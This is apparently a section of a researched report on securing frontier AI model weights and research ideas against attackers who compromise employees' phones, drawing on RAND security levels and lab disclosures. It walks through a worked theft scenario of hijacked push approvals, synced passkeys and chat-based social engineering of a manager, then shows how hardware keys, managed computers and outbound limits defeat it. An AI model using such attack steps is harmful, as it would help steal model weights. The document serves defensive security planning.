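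The speed of the response matters as much as the limit. If a security team reviews outbound traffic once a week, the attacker could take up to 350 GB (70 per cent of the four-bit copy) before the review. If an alarm cuts the connection within an hour, the attacker gets about 2 GB. But an alarm based only on volume will miss an attacker who stays within the usual amount. RAND's fourth level deals with this by requiring every communication to match a known type of legitimate use, and raising an alert for any that doesn't.

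It is also safer to set the limit in hardware, for instance with a cable that can't carry more, because an attacker who takes over the network could change a limit set in software.

RAND suggests that approved researchers could each send out 1 GB a month from the secure server, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one account would need 2,000 months to send out a 2 TB model. But all 50 together could send out 600 GB a year, which is 30 per cent of the model and far above the total of 1 per cent a year that RAND gives for the same arrangement. A lab therefore has to set the total first and divide it among its researchers.

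The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Public services are a problem because they send out so much data. Five per cent of 2 TB is 100 GB, or about 25 billion tokens of text at four bytes each. A service that produced a million tokens a second would use up that year's allowance in about seven hours. The lab would have to spread the service over many servers with separate limits, or treat text answers differently from other data. The case for a low limit is much stronger for research systems, where far less data has to leave.

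### Rooms without phones

The controls so far protect the weights, but they don't stop a compromised phone from picking up conversations through its microphone. For the most sensitive conversations, staff should leave their phones in lockers outside a soundproof room. The rule has to include personal laptops, smart watches and wireless earphones, which also have microphones. A wired telephone in the room lets people reach those inside in an emergency.

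These rooms protect ideas and also help protect the weights. For its fourth security level, RAND says staff should discuss the design of the security system only in secure places.

Staff also have to protect what they write down in the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend locking away notebooks and photographs of whiteboards after use. Staff should not take those photographs with a phone.

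### One attacker, two labs

Suppose an attacker fully controls a researcher's phone. The researcher can run experiments on the lab's newest model but does not have permission to read its weights. Her manager can grant that permission.

Suppose an attacker has compromised the phone of an employee whose lab uses push approvals, synced passkeys and sign-off by chat. The attacker reads her messages for two weeks and learns that her manager will be flying on Friday evening. At six that evening, the attacker starts a login from a rented server, using the password stored on her phone. The lab's system sends a push request to the phone, and the attacker hides the notification and approves the request. If a service asks for a passkey instead, the attacker uses the phone to sign in with the synced passkey.

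The attacker now poses as the researcher and messages the manager, asking for read access to the weights to fix a test before Monday. The manager, who is at the airport, replies with a thumbs-up. The lab's chat software treats this as approval and grants access. When the manager asks in a private message what went wrong with the test, the attacker gives a plausible answer and deletes the exchange from the researcher's phone.

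The copying starts at once and takes about 44 hours, so the attacker has the weights by Sunday afternoon. The attacker hacked only one phone, and the manager was honest. The attack succeeded even though the lab required two people to be involved in every grant of access.

Now suppose the researcher works at a lab with the controls described above. The attacker can still read her messages and hear whatever she says near her phone. But the login from the rented server fails because logging in requires her hardware key and a managed computer. The token from her chat app gives access only to that app. The help desk tells the caller who claims to have lost both keys to come to the office. Her coding agent does not accept instructions from her phone.

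The attacker, posing as the researcher, again asks the manager for access by chat. The manager has nothing to approve, because requests appear only in the approval system and only when the researcher signs them on her own computer. He tells her to file one. If he mentions the message to the researcher in person on Monday, the lab discovers the attack.

The attacker's best remaining option is to trick a colleague of the researcher. Posing as the researcher, the attacker asks the colleague to have the weights copied to a new test server, and the colleague may believe the message and file the request. The approver then sees the exact destination, and the system refuses any server that isn't on the lab's list. If the destination is a genuine lab server, the weights go there, but the attacker still can't log in to it.

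The attacker could also send the colleague a document that exploits a flaw in his computer's software. If this works, the attacker controls a managed computer and can act whenever the colleague touches his key. For the first time, the attacker has something the lab's servers will accept. But the colleague has no standing right to read the weights, so the attacker still needs a second person to sign a request on another computer. Even then, the interface doesn't offer a full copy, and the outbound limit would stretch the theft over weeks. The attacker has used the phone to choose a victim and write a convincing message, but it is of no further use. After that, the lab's safety depends on how well it protects and monitors its computers.

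### What RAND and the labs have published

RAND introduces these controls gradually. Each level includes everything from the levels below it:

| RAND level | What it adds against a compromised phone |
|---|---|
| 1 | A second proof of identity at login, usually a texted code or an authenticator app. An attacker who controls the phone can read both. |
| 2 | Hardware security keys or other FIDO logins, and weights only on servers |
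| 3 | No direct reading of weights, two approvers for changes to sensitive code, and limits on outbound data from some interfaces |
| 4 | At least 24 hours between proposing and making a change to the code that gives access to weights, outbound limits in hardware, and no phones near the machines that hold weights |
| 5 | Weights on a fully isolated network for everything except public use, and nobody working on the system alone |

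Level 4 is the natural comparison for a lab worried about zero-click attacks by states. A lab at level 3 has most of the login controls but lacks the 24-hour wait and the ban on phones. RAND's experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

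The SL5 Task Force is working on a standard for that level. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Only approved and signed code runs there, and two people must authorise critical operations. A physical limit on outbound data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. A phone could not log in to such a network because it would have no connection to use.

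Outsiders can't easily check what the labs say about their own security. When Anthropic activated the third of its safety levels in 2025, it said that it used more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights, limits on outbound data, and a rule that work computers run only approved programs. Anthropic said these measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for states, so by its own description the system was not built mainly for the kind of attacker behind Triangulation. In its report on the measures, Anthropic also wrote that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

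OpenAI said in 2024 that access to the storage for its research models' weights required approval from several people, and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels like RAND's for models with particular dangerous capabilities, but a recommendation does not show which controls staff actually work under. "Two-party authorisation" is just as vague without details, because it could describe either of the labs in the example. A useful disclosure would state whether anyone can approve access from a phone.

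Outside opinions about current practice differ. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which would fall short of RAND's level 2. He expected this to become less common. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts frontier labs at about level 3. It also mentions a report that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Reaching a model is different from stealing its weights, but contractors' accounts still need the same controls as employees'.

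### Lost keys and calls at night

If 5 per cent of a lab's 1,000 employees lose a key each year, the security desk deals with about one case a week, and most of those people can use their spare the same day. That is a modest burden for closing a route that attackers like to use.

RAND's level 5 goes much further by ruling out any recovery system for the passwords and keys that protect the weights, because such a system would give attackers another way in. If a password or key is lost, the data are lost permanently. Frontier models are expensive to train, so few labs would accept this risk without a precaution. Splitting the key among several people reduces the risk without letting any one of them bypass the rule.

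On-call engineers are a harder case, because a service may fail at three in the morning, when the engineer responsible has only a phone within reach. The phone can deliver the alarm, but the engineer then has to open a managed laptop and use a hardware key, which may add ten minutes. Most repairs, such as restarting a server or going back to yesterday's version of a program, do not require reading the weights, so the lab can approve a short list of them in advance.

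For emergencies that still need a second approval, a lab can keep two people on call. An attacker would look first for an emergency procedure that lets one person skip the second approval, and could cause the emergency. At level 5, RAND accepts that the service may stay down rather than let anyone break a security rule. A company with paying customers will find that difficult, and might reasonably choose a weaker rule for the systems that serve the public than for those that hold its newest models.

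### Slower research

Some researchers need the weights themselves, especially those who study how a model works inside. RAND acknowledges that popular software for this research and for finding faults gives users full access to the weights, so it does not fit any of the three safer arrangements. A lab would have to rewrite these tools or move the work to an isolated room.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces make cutting access less disruptive, because people can do more without it.

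Security restrictions could disrupt training across several sites the most. The *Security Architecture Overview* keeps each enclave in one building and requires staff to use encrypted storage devices to move any data above the outbound limit. It says this may make training across distant data centres infeasible. A lab that depends on such training would have to give up some speed or security.

### Two compromised approvers

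If approvals happen only on managed computers, infecting both approvers' phones does not help an attacker. Compromising two computers is harder, but how much protection this provides depends heavily on how many people can approve access.

Suppose each approver's computer has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, and the risks are independent. If only two particular people can approve access, the chance that both computers are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If any two of four people can approve it, the chance that at least two computers are compromised is about 0.06 per cent. With a pool of 20, it is about 1.7 per cent, roughly 170 times higher than with two. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows that a lab can greatly weaken its two-person rule by giving too many people the right to approve.

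As with phones, the risks are not really independent. The lab can give approvers different kinds of computer, or simple machines that do little except display and sign requests. RAND's 24-hour wait is meant to stop an attacker with access to several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change while everyone else is asleep. These measures don't stop two employees who have both agreed to help the attacker, but the outbound limit still applies to them, and people are still monitoring it.

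### Ideas that leak by voice

None of these controls stops an infected phone from recording a researcher's explanation of a new training method, so the lab also has to limit what any one phone can record.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting ideas. The lab divides its research into parts and tells people only about the parts they need for their work. From their third level, each part has a code name that doesn't hint at its content and a list of people allowed to know about it. They also forbid using personal devices for AI research, and suggest either removing work email from phones or allowing it only through an approved app. An attacker who compromises one phone then learns what its owner knows about one or two projects, rather than about everything the lab is working on.

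Protecting ideas disrupts research more than protecting weights does. Only a small share of staff need access to the weights, but nearly all researchers discuss ideas, and they get many of their own from colleagues on other projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for ideas than for weights at the two highest security levels, where the lab may also have to restrict travel and remote work. A lab could sensibly protect its weights to a higher level than its ideas, and reserve its phone-free rooms and strictest compartments for the few ideas it most needs to hide.
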